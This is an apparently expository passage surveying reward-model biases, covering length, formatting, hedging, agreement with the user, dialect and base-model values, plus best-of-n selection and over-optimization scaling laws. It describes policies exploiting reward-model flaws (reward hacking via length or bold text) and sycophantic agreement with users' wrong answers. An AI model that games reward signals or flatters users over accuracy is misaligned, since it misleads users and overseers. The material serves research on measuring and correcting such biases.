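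The length-only experiment replaced the reward model with the formula $1 - |\text{length}/L - 1|$, where $L$ is a target length. With WebGPT's target of 156 tokens, a 156-token response scored 1 and a 78-token response scored 0.5, regardless of content. Policies trained this way did about as well as those trained with a learned reward.

The judges in this comparison were simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, which may favor length themselves, but such a bias can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while picking the longest of eight responses from the policy before training gave 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discourages repetition, so a policy trained to write more becomes more descriptive. Without the penalty, responses grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to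 53%. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that these reward models added little beyond length, but weaker evidence that the policies didn't improve.

The reward models also relied on length far more than the data seems to justify. The longer response is the preferred one in only 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, yet scores correlated with length at 0.72. Singhal and colleagues tracked individual training pairs over several passes through the data and found that the gap between the two scores stayed near zero for most pairs. The pairs with large gaps mostly fitted the rule that longer is better, and when the model was confidently wrong, it had usually preferred the longer response. Length is easy to learn, and it can dominate the scores when a model learns little else from noisy labels.

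Removing preference pairs until longer and shorter responses were preferred equally often had mixed effects. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length fell to −0.13, but accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, so the reward model had learned almost nothing besides length. On RLCD, the correlation barely changed, from 0.67 to 0.62. On Stack, the policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote shorter responses than the untrained policy (148 tokens against 203), but beat the policy trained with the ordinary reward model 57% of the time.

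### Newer models can penalize long answers

These reward models are weak by current standards, and their bias doesn't describe the best ones now available. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five single-score reward models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct try each problem 100 times, and kept one wrong answer (184 words on average) and one correct answer (171 words). The same model then rewrote the correct answer to be much wordier, which brought it to 477 words. The researchers recorded how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one:

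| Reward model | Correct answer is concise | Correct answer is verbose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

(The three Skywork models belong to the V2 series.)

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, has the classic bias toward longer answers. It doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones of similar length, and its 83.7% score comes from favoring the longer text. The other four do worse when the correct answer is verbose. AllenAI-Llama-8B scores the shorter, wrong answer higher in 44% of these cases. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data curated to remove the preference for verbosity, which overcorrected.

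That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't vary the training data and so can't confirm it. The 8B model that wrote the padding may also have added clumsy or mistaken steps, which a good reward model should mark down. Even a flawless 477-word solution to a grade-school problem is arguably worse than a 171-word one. But a penalty large enough to rank a wrong answer first is hard to defend.

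Skywork-Qwen-8B did much better on RM-Bench when the right answer had the richer style, which suggests nearly the opposite bias from the GSM8K experiment. However, the longer answer in RM-Bench is a natural one compared with its summary, while the longer answer in the GSM8K experiment is a padded version of a natural one. A reward model can prefer a natural answer to its summary and still dislike padding.

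### Correlations that disagree

There are several ways to measure how much a score depends on length, and they can give opposite answers. The simplest is to pool responses to many prompts and correlate score with length. Another is to compute the correlation separately for each prompt and average the results. In this invented example, a reward model scores three responses to each of two prompts:

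| Prompt | Length in words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Name the capital of Australia | 10 | 1.2 |
| | 20 | 1.0 |
| | 30 | 0.8 |
| Explain how a bill becomes law | 200 | 3.2 |
| | 250 | 3.0 |
| | 300 | 2.8 |

Within each prompt, longer responses score lower, and the correlation between length and score is −1. Across all six responses to the two prompts, the correlation is +0.92, because the prompt that needs long answers also has higher scores. Best-of-n would still pick the shortest response to each prompt.

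The pooled correlation also depends on the constant offset in each prompt's scores, which Bradley-Terry training does not determine. Subtracting 3 from every score for the second prompt leaves the rankings within each prompt unchanged but moves the pooled correlation from +0.92 to −0.98.

Fein and colleagues' results show the same disagreement in real models. They measured the pooled correlation on RewardBench 2, and the within-prompt correlation on 64 responses per prompt from a small Llama model:

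| Reward model | Pooled, RewardBench 2 | Within prompt, AlpacaEval | Within prompt, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.611 | +0.168 | +0.297 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.267 | +0.134 | +0.022 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.465 | +0.088 | −0.024 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.296 | +0.065 | −0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | +0.369 | −0.061 | +0.030 |

AllenAI-Llama-8B looks strongly biased toward length in the pooled column but roughly neutral within prompts. It penalizes verbosity the most when the correct answer is padded. The columns use different datasets, and the pooled ones are rank correlations, so the exact numbers aren't comparable. The within-prompt figures are the relevant ones for best-of-n because they cover responses that compete with each other. They are close to zero for the newer models on GSM8K, probably because a policy's own answers to one question vary much less in length than the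 padded rewrites.

A less technical check is to count how often the longest response wins. *PIKA* (2025), which describes a synthetic training dataset, reports a pooled correlation of 0.31 for 5,000 prompts with five responses each, while the longest response won for 30.8% of prompts. The paper concludes from this that length doesn't dominate, but 30.8% is about one and a half times the 20% expected if length made no difference.

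None of these figures separates the effect of length from that of quality, since the longest response may also be the best. The GSM8K experiment partly addresses this by holding correctness fixed, but like RATE's double rewriting, it relies on a language model to change the length without changing anything else that matters.

### Whether a reward model should ignore length

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as spurious if the expected true quality of a response doesn't depend on it once the prompt and all other listed features are known. Whether length is spurious therefore depends on which other features are listed. If the list includes the amount of relevant information, length is probably spurious. If it includes only surface features such as tone and confidence, length partly indicates how much relevant information a response contains,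 and a correction that removes the influence of length will also remove some of that signal.

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) split the quality that a judge perceives into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length, and information mass, which usually grows with length. They measured information mass by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the prompt. GPT-4 both wrote and judged the responses. When they repeated a response three times in a row, it lost to the original more often than it won. Responses full of broad, unrelated details lost too. When they asked for detailed or concise answers without lowering desirability, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones.

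This evidence suggests that GPT-4 favors information more than length itself, and that a correction for every extra word would also penalize useful detail. But unpredictable text isn't necessarily useful. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, where the task is to decide whether a tweet is offensive, GPT-4 chose an answer with more than 500 words of reasoning, while people preferred the concise one. The experiments also tested a language model acting as a judge, and a trained reward model may respond differently to repetition.

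Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that the right amount of influence for length depends on the prompt. A request to explain something as if to a five-year-old calls for a fuller answer, they say, while a question about what makes garlic spicy calls for a direct one. They divided WebGPT pairs into length-sensitive and length-neutral groups and measured how often reward models ranked them wrongly:

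| Reward model | Errors, length-sensitive | Errors, length-neutral | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19% | 64% | 62.2% |
| Trained on length-balanced pairs | 44% | 37% | 59.1% |
| Length weight set by the prompt | 30% | 47% | 63.2% |

Bu and colleagues see the jump from 19% to 44% as a drawback of suppressing length everywhere. Zhao and colleagues interpret a similar pattern in their own data differently. They argue that a biased model can rank a pair correctly just by favoring length when the chosen response is longer, so lower accuracy on those pairs shows that the model has stopped relying on length.

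The table can't settle this, because Bu and colleagues grouped the pairs by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, not by what each prompt called for. The error rates imply that about 59% of the pairs are in the length-sensitive group. If those are the pairs with a longer chosen response, always picking the longer one would score 59%, as high as the balanced model and only 3 points below the ordinary one. Overall accuracy on such data would therefore reward a preference for longer responses.

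The test of trained policies is more convincing. With GPT-4o as the judge, the policy trained with prompt-dependent length weights won 37% of comparisons against the ordinary policy and lost 28%. Its responses were shorter on average (228 against 261), so a judge that favors length would have favored the ordinary policy. The policy trained with the balanced reward model cut the average length to 125, but won only 25% of comparisons and lost 45%. The test used only one dataset and one small base model, but it supports adjusting for the prompt over suppressing length uniformly.

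Fein and colleagues set a narrower goal. They want length not to cause differences in reward when correctness is the same, but they don't require scores to be unrelated to length overall. This suits math, where a solution is right or wrong. For an essay or advice, someone still has to decide which qualities to hold fixed.

People want answers of different lengths to the same prompt. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) trains one policy to follow the weights a user sets for helpfulness and verbosity. If a long answer scores 7 for helpfulness and 8 for verbosity, and a short one scores 6 and 3, weights of 0.8 and −0.6 favor the short answer by 3.0 to 0.8. Putting all the weight on helpfulness favors the long one by 7 to 6.

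Asking users directly how much length matters to them may work better than inferring it from their past ratings. Chen and colleagues found that people differ consistently in how much length affects their ratings, and that those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight, even in other conversations. But the median participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate a personal weight well. Personal information improved predictions of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points.

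## Biases toward formatting, confidence, agreement and dialect

Correcting a reward model for length can leave its other biases in place. Wang, Xiong and colleagues adjusted ArmoRM's scores for verbosity, but the model still scores a response with bold text higher than the same response without it 98% of the time.

### Formatting

That figure comes from Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), who tested reward models and language model judges in *From Lists to Emojis*. They collected language models' responses to real user prompts, kept those with a particular pattern, such as a list, and removed the pattern to make a second version of each. They used 200 such pairs for each pattern. An unbiased model should prefer the version with the pattern about half the time, counting a tie as half a win.

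| Pattern | ArmoRM | ArmoRM's parent | OffsetBias | GPT-4 Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 98% | 95.5% | 77.5% | 89.5% |
| Lists | 50.5% | 68.5% | 84% | 75.8% |
| Emoji | 55% | 15% | 28% | 86.8% |
| Exclamation marks | 34.5% | 28.5% | 38% | 80.5% |
| Links | 27% | 64.5% | 62% | 87.3% |
| Affirmative tone | 28.5% | 59.5% | 30.5% | 88.8% |

ArmoRM is the only multi-objective model in the test. OffsetBias, a version of ArmoRM's parent model trained to remove several biases, prefers lists more strongly than the parent does.

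With 200 pairs, a result within about 7 points of 50% could be chance, so ArmoRM has no clear preference about lists or emoji. Zhang and colleagues credit its content-related attributes with reducing format bias, but by their 50% standard, ArmoRM is biased against exclamation marks, links and an affirmative tone. Across the six patterns, its win rates differ from 50% by an average of 19 points, a modest improvement on its parent's 24. The verbosity adjustment may have contributed to the low rates for links and affirmative phrases, because these add text, while bold adds only a few asterisks.

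A win rate shows how often a pattern helps but not by how much. If bold text added 0.001 to every score, it would win every matched pair but almost never change the ranking of two responses with different content. A small bias matters when scores are close, as in an example from *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026). For a prompt about why leaves change color in autumn, ArmoRM's parent model gives −3.047 to a short, correct answer and a higher score, −3.031, to a longer answer that has bold text and several paragraphs but invents an "autumn hormone".

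Shinoda and colleagues tested three single-score reward models for formatting bias. They compared each model's accuracy on RewardBench pairs where the better response had more of a formatting feature with its accuracy on pairs where the better response had less. They also had each model pick the best and worst of five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, and counted how often the best had more of the feature than the worst.

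| Feature | Measure | GRM (2B) | ArmoRM's parent | INF-ORM (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph breaks | Accuracy, better response has more / fewer | 92.8 / 90.7 | 93.2 / 75.6 | 97.8 / 93.9 |
| | Best response has more | 55.9% | 57.4% | 55.4% |
| Exclamation marks | Accuracy, better response has more / fewer | 94.3 / 85.6 | 90.8 / 71.1 | 97.9 / 90.7 |
| | Best response has more | 67.6% | 52.0% | 65.0% |
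| Bold text | Accuracy, better response has more / less | 94.0 / 100 | 94.0 / 66.7 | 98.0 / 66.7 |
| | Best response has more | 65.3% | 67.1% | 66.8% |

The accuracies of 66.7% and 100% for bold text match two and three correct answers out of three, so that group probably contains very few pairs. The other figures for bold text are more informative, and show that all three models chose the response with more bold text about two thirds of the time.

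The tests give different results for how exclamation marks affect ArmoRM's parent. It is 20 points more accurate when the better response has more of them, which suggests a preference for them. But it is nearly neutral when choosing among five responses, and in the matched pairs it scores the version without them higher. The results probably differ because exclamation marks in ordinary responses come with other features, such as a friendly opening or greater length. Only the matched pairs hold those features fixed, so they are the best evidence of the marks' own effect. RM-Bench can't isolate this effect because it changes Markdown as a whole.

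Some of these preferences start with the raters. On the chatbot-comparison site, 18.5% of the responses that people preferred contained exclamation marks, compared with 15.8% of those they rejected. In UltraFeedback, exclamation marks were less common in preferred responses (22.5%) than in rejected ones (24.0%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback has weaker format biases because GPT-4 graded specific qualities, such as truthfulness, instead of giving one general verdict. This would favor attribute ratings, although the two datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and raters.

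### Confidence

Fein and colleagues tested for confidence bias in the same five single-score models they used for length. They compared "The answer is X" with a version that begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The questions came from four sets with checkable answers, covering math, general knowledge and reasoning.

A direct correct answer is arguably better than a hedged one, so some penalty for hedging is reasonable. Fein and colleagues' standard is that a good reward model should still rank a hedged correct answer above any wrong one. Among wrong answers, it should prefer the hedged version, which at least warns the reader. The last two columns of the table are simple averages over the four question sets.

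| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Hedged correct answer beats direct wrong one | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 points | 40% | 34% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 points | 28% | 5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 points | 53% | 13% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 points | 52% | 26% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 points | 46% | 5% |

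Hedging the correct answer lowers accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average, and even the two best models then score only slightly above chance. All five models also prefer a confident wrong answer to a hedged wrong one on every question set, with one exception. On PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with plausible wrong options, AllenAI-Llama-8B prefers the hedged answer 63% of the time.

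The preference for directness hardly depends on whether the reward model ranks the answers correctly. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Skywork-Qwen-8B scores the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged one 99.8% of the time when it ranks the answers correctly, and 98.7% when it doesn't. Training a policy on such scores would reward it for dropping hedges whether or not it could answer the question correctly.

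In a second test, Fein and colleagues attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to an answer and recorded which label each model scored highest. They then checked whether that label was higher on questions that the model ranked correctly. The correlation was positive but weak for the better models (0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, 0.27 for AllenAI-Llama-8B and 0.18 for Skywork-Qwen-8B) and close to zero for the other two.

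These results concern one hedging phrase and short factual answers. They may not apply to medical or legal questions where experts are uncertain and a good answer would explain that uncertainty.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Fein and colleagues tested a narrow version of it by adding "I think the answer is X" to the user's message. They used only questions that the reward model answered correctly without this hint, so a change of answer couldn't be justified as deference to a better-informed user.

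| Reward model | Sides with the user's wrong answer | Keeps the correct answer when the user suggests it |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

The last column provides a baseline for the one before it. Every model had already ranked the correct answer first, so a user suggesting that same answer should not change the ranking. Yet DeBERTa drops the correct answer from first place 40% of the time, and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B does so 16% of the time. Their rankings evidently change when almost anything is added to the prompt, and this instability may explain part of their apparent sycophancy. AllenAI-Llama-8B almost never drops a correct answer that the user supports, but it switches to the user's wrong answer 58% of the time, which is much clearer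 evidence of a preference for agreement.

How often a reward model favors a user's mistake depends on the subject. Skywork-Llama-8B does so on 51% of grade-school math questions but only 12% of PlausibleQA questions. Agreement can also be useful. On questions AllenAI-Llama-8B would otherwise have gotten wrong, a correct suggestion from the user moved it to the right answer 70% to 96% of the time, depending on the question set.

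### Answer order and the style of particular language models

The order of the options in a multiple-choice prompt can affect a reward model's scores, although the order of the candidate responses can't, because the model scores each response separately. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option through positions A to D and measured accuracy at each. On the math questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions was 28 points for DeBERTa and between 8 and 17 for the newer models. On MMLU, it was 15 points for DeBERTa and between 1 and 5 for the others.

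Similar effects appeared when the options were in an ordinary sentence. Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on math differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last, but by only 2 points on MMLU. DeBERTa did better when the correct option came last, while the newer models mostly did better when it came first. This probably matters little in practice, because few chatbot prompts list the possible answers.

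Reward models may also favor text that resembles the writing of particular language models. To measure this, Fein and colleagues asked how predictable a response is to one language model compared with others:

$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = \frac{\log P_m(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)} - \underset{p \neq m}{\text{median}}\; \frac{\log P_p(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}$$

Here $P_m(y \mid x)$ is the probability that language model $m$ assigns to response $y$ after prompt $x$. Dividing by the number of bytes makes long and short responses comparable. A positive value means the response is more typical of $m$ than of the nine other models in the comparison.

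Across 4,800 responses to real user prompts, the average absolute correlation between this measure and the reward was about 0.1 for each reward model. Some individual correlations were larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The highest corresponds to about 14% of the variation in reward ranks.

Fein and colleagues interpret this as style contaminating the rewards. But text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may also be better than text typical of older or smaller models, and the correlation doesn't control for quality. It also pools responses to different prompts, which can distort correlations with reward, as it does for length. A reward model might also favor the style of its own base model, which would inflate the scores of a policy built on the same base. The evidence for this is mixed. The correlation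 with the reward model's own base is 0.19 for Skywork-Llama-8B and 0.11 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, but only 0.06 for Skywork-Qwen-8B and −0.05 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B.

### Dialect

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) compared how 17 reward models treat African American Language and White Mainstream English, often called Standard American English. The models include the one ArmoRM was built from, but apparently none with attribute heads. The researchers took 1,843 RewardBench examples without code and translated the prompts and responses into African American Language with rules for grammar and pronunciation. Speakers of the dialect had checked the grammar rules in earlier work.

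All 17 models were less accurate on the translated pairs, by 4 points on average and 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One prompt is a request for a partner's iPhone PIN. In White Mainstream English, the reward model scores a refusal higher than a response that supplies a PIN. When the prompt is translated to "What my partner iPhone PIN?" and the responses are translated too, the response that supplies a PIN scores higher.

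The models also scored the translated responses lower. The effect size (Cohen's $d$, the average difference divided by the standard deviation) ranged from 0.44 to 1.03, which is medium to large. When the prompt was in African American Language, every model still scored replies in White Mainstream English higher, with effects from 0.34 to 0.85. Mire and colleagues conclude that reward models steer conversations toward White Mainstream English. This does not settle whether a chatbot should mirror a user's dialect, and they cite a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

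The rule-based translation makes the size of these effects uncertain. Reviewers rated text translated with the pronunciation rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, and one translated response contains the word "uploat". A reward model that penalizes spelling mistakes would also penalize this text. On 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly tweets, the preference for White Mainstream English largely disappeared. Six models favored it, nine favored African American Language, and two had no significant preference. But these texts had no prompts and don't resemble chatbot responses, so this test is imperfect too.

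Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, ran a different test on ten newer reward models. The test used 1,200 reasoning problems, each written in both dialects, and paired both versions of each problem with the same correct answer. A positive gap means the answer scored higher after the White Mainstream English prompt.

| Task | Average gap in score |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Math | +0.04 (not significant) |
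| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

All four effects are small, with Cohen's $d$ no larger than 0.25, and their sign depends on both the task and the model. An Allen Institute for AI reward model built on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B has a gap of +0.41, while the one built on the instruction-tuned version has a gap of −0.19.

Two of the ten are QRM models, which have attribute heads and a gating network like ArmoRM's. Their gaps are +0.01 and −0.07, but raw gaps aren't comparable across models because the models' scales differ widely. Dividing each model's t-statistic by the square root of the number of problems gives a standardized effect, which is 0.14 and −0.10 for the QRM models and ranges from −0.31 to 0.42 across all ten. The QRM models are less sensitive to the prompt's dialect than some single-score models, but two other models show almost no effect.

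The two papers are compatible, mainly because they vary different things. Mire and colleagues changed the dialect of the response, the text a reward model is supposed to judge, while Elle changed only the prompt. Bradley-Terry training doesn't determine how scores compare across prompts, so small, unstable gaps are expected there, and they matter only to a developer who filters responses across prompts. The type of text may also contribute to the different results, since one study used chat responses with altered spelling and the other used reasoning problems with fixed answers.

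Elle also scored single words as answers to a question about what "the greatest thing ever" is. Words found only in the dialect texts, such as "lil", scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than words found only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". This rules out a simple penalty on dialect vocabulary, but it is weak evidence of a preference for dialect, because "regardless" is a poor answer to the question in any dialect.

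### Values inherited from the base model

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) reports that every open reward model it covers gave higher average scores to left-leaning statements than to right-leaning ones. The researchers also fine-tuned models on datasets of true and false statements, after removing explicitly political content, and found the same bias in 11 of 12 cases. The bias was usually larger in larger models. These experiments do not show whether the bias comes from the preference data or from the underlying language model.

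*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a reward model's biases can come from its base model. The study covers ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The researchers then used word lists that psychologists had validated to compare the ranks of words about agency (individual achievement, such as "success") and communion (relationships, such as "love").

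Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever. The effects were medium-sized, with Cohen's $d$ between 0.40 and 0.43. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama.

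The language models themselves differ in the same way. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Gemma and Llama assign to each token, using the formula

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

where $p$ is Gemma's probability and $q$ is Llama's. If Gemma gives a word a probability of 0.1 and Llama gives it 0.5, the result is 0.48. The first factor keeps tokens that neither model would ever write from dominating the list. For the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" had the highest value, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 combinations of Llama and Gemma models that they compared, from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

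A controlled experiment provides much stronger evidence of inheritance. The researchers trained single-score reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical preference pairs and settings. With 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. It took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to largely remove the gap. Models built on Qwen favored communion even more than Gemma-based ones, and they still differed from the other two families after 100,000 pairs.

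Ordinary chatbot use differs greatly from giving single-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Christian and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same pattern in answers of several tokens, but nobody has shown how often this bias changes the ranking of two full responses. It would matter most for prompts that ask for advice or opinions, where one good answer might stress independence and another family ties. It is also unclear what an unbiased score would be for such prompts.

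The paper cites the work behind URM and QRM, so the ten models probably include some with attribute heads, but it doesn't analyze them separately. Inheritance could be stronger in models trained only on ratings. HelpSteer2 has 21,362 rated responses, far fewer than the 100,000 pairs needed here, although a rating and a preference pair don't carry the same information.

### Biases that no head names

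ArmoRM has a head for verbosity but none for bold text, agreement with the user or dialect. Its honesty head might react to some overconfident answers, but no head measures how confidently a response is worded. If the raters favored one of these features, or the backbone associates it with quality, it can raise several attribute scores a little. The effect on a combined score with fixed weights is

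$$\Delta s = \sum_i w_i\, \delta_i$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change that the feature causes in attribute score $i$. Suppose confident wording raises the predicted helpfulness of a response by 0.10, its correctness by 0.20 and its coherence by 0.10. With the weights that Wang, Dong and colleagues used to train policies (0.65, 0.8 and 0.45), the combined score rises by 0.27. A developer who reads the attribute scores sees a response that seems slightly better in three ways. A response that really was more helpful, correct and coherent could have exactly the same scores.

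As with verbosity, no set of positive weights removes the effect if every $\delta_i$ is positive. ArmoRM has a verbosity score to subtract, but it has no equivalent for the other features. A program can easily measure some of them without a reward head by counting asterisks or exclamation marks. Detecting dialect requires a classifier, and measuring agreement requires comparing the response with what the user said.

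ArmoRM's heads probably share any formatting bias. Shinoda and colleagues found that the neurons in ArmoRM's parent model whose activity correlates most with formatting features are mostly in the early layers. ArmoRM shares its parent's backbone, so all its heads depend on a hidden state that these neurons help produce.

Attribute heads can still help to locate a bias once somebody has built matched pairs for it. In the hedging test, for example, if a correct answer begins with "I'm not entirely sure", a lower helpfulness score may be reasonable because the reader gets less assurance, but a lower correctness score is harder to justify because the answer itself hasn't changed. A multi-objective model lets a developer measure these two effects separately, while a single-score model merges them. None of these studies reports such a test. Even for ArmoRM, Zhang and colleagues give one win rate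 per pattern, so the heads responsible for its preference for bold text remain unknown.

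## Choosing the best of n responses and filtering data across prompts

A reward model's bias toward length or bold text may change scores only slightly, but a developer who keeps the highest-scoring of many responses will tend to select those whose scores the bias raised most.

### How selection magnifies a bias

In this invented example, a reward model's score is the quality of a response plus half its length:

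$$s = q + 0.5\,\ell$$

Quality and length are independent, and each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1.12. Its correlation with quality is 0.89, so this reward model would do well on most tests.

With 16 responses to choose from, the expected top score is 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Each feature rises in proportion to its correlation with the score, which is 0.89 for quality and 0.45 for length, so the selected response gains on average 1.58 standard deviations in quality and 0.79 in length. If the policy's responses average 300 words with a standard deviation of 100, the selected ones average 379 words, even though length adds nothing to their quality. Selecting by an unbiased score would raise quality by 1.77 standard deviations, so the bias reduces the quality gain by 0.19.

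The effect grows with n even though the reward model stays the same. With 405 responses, the expected top score is about 2.97 standard deviations above the mean, and the selected response gains 2.66 in quality and 1.33 in length.

The effect of the length bias also depends on how much the candidates differ in quality. If their quality has a standard deviation of only 0.2, choosing the best of 16 raises quality by 0.13 and length by 1.64. So when a strong policy writes 16 almost equally good answers, the length bias mostly determines which one is chosen.

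### How far best-of-n moves from the policy

Researchers usually measure the strength of selection by the KL divergence between the selected responses and the policy's ordinary ones. For best-of-n, the standard formula is

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

To derive the formula, let $u$ be the fraction of the policy's possible responses that score below a given response. That response is selected if the other $n-1$ samples all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by $n u^{n-1}$. With $n = 16$, the highest-scoring response becomes 16 times as likely, and the median response becomes 2,048 times less likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected responses gives the formula.

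The KL divergence is 1.84 for $n = 16$ and 5.0 for $n = 405$. Each further unit requires nearly three times as many samples, so a divergence of 10 requires about 60,000 samples.

The derivation assumes no two responses tie, so in general the formula is only an upper bound, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists it as one. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares it with the exact divergence, which can level off as n grows. For example, if a policy can write only ten equally likely responses, the divergence can't exceed log 10, about 2.3, however many samples the developer takes.

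The formula doesn't depend on the reward model. Selecting for correctness and selecting for the number of asterisks give the same KL divergence if neither produces ties, so the divergence measures how strongly a developer has selected, not whether the result is better.

### When the score rises and quality falls

In the example above, stronger selection always improves quality, but by less than an unbiased score would. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive this for a score that equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. The gain in score divides between quality and noise in proportion to their variances, so this kind of error can never make quality fall as the score rises. Here quality accounts for 1 of the 1.25 units of variance, so it gets 80% of the gain (1.58 of 1.97 points).

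Over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising while quality falls, needs a further cause. Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and selection then picks answers so long that the extra length no longer improves them.

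A small change to the example produces this pattern. Suppose average length is ideal and the true value of a response is $q - \ell^2$, while the reward model still scores it as $q + 0.5\,\ell$. The table shows the expected gains over a random response:

| Responses to choose from | Gain in score | Gain in true value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.15 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 1.97 | 1.10 |
| 50 | 2.51 | 1.16 |
| 405 | 3.32 | 1.06 |
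| 10,000 | 4.31 | 0.66 |

To measure over-optimization in real models, Gao and colleagues needed far more quality judgments than they could buy from people. They let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgment. Its output was the gold score, and it labeled 100,000 preference pairs. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs, and used them to select responses. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-n followed

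$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted for each reward model. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak comes at a divergence of 4, or about 148 samples. Losing the whole gain would take a divergence of 16, or about 24 million samples. Best-of-n therefore over-optimizes slowly, and a developer who samples 16 responses may never reach the peak.

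The researchers chose this formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger reward models gave higher peaks and smaller declines. Reinforcement learning followed a different curve and needed a much larger KL divergence for the same gain, so equal KL divergence doesn't mean equal optimization across the two methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also found over-optimization in DPO and similar methods, and a length correction didn't remove it.

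More training data raises the highest gold score a reward model can reach, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, newer reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 responses per prompt. They found that this peak score grows roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data. By this rule, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the peak slightly less than going from 3,000 to 30,000 does.

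Their results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. For the smallest reward model, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit explains 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for $M$ and 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. The results don't distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$ nearly as well, since $\log M$ explains 99.0%. The experiment also kept 300 comparisons per prompt throughout, so the number of prompts grew with the number of comparisons, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the benefit credited to more comparisons may have come from more varied prompts.

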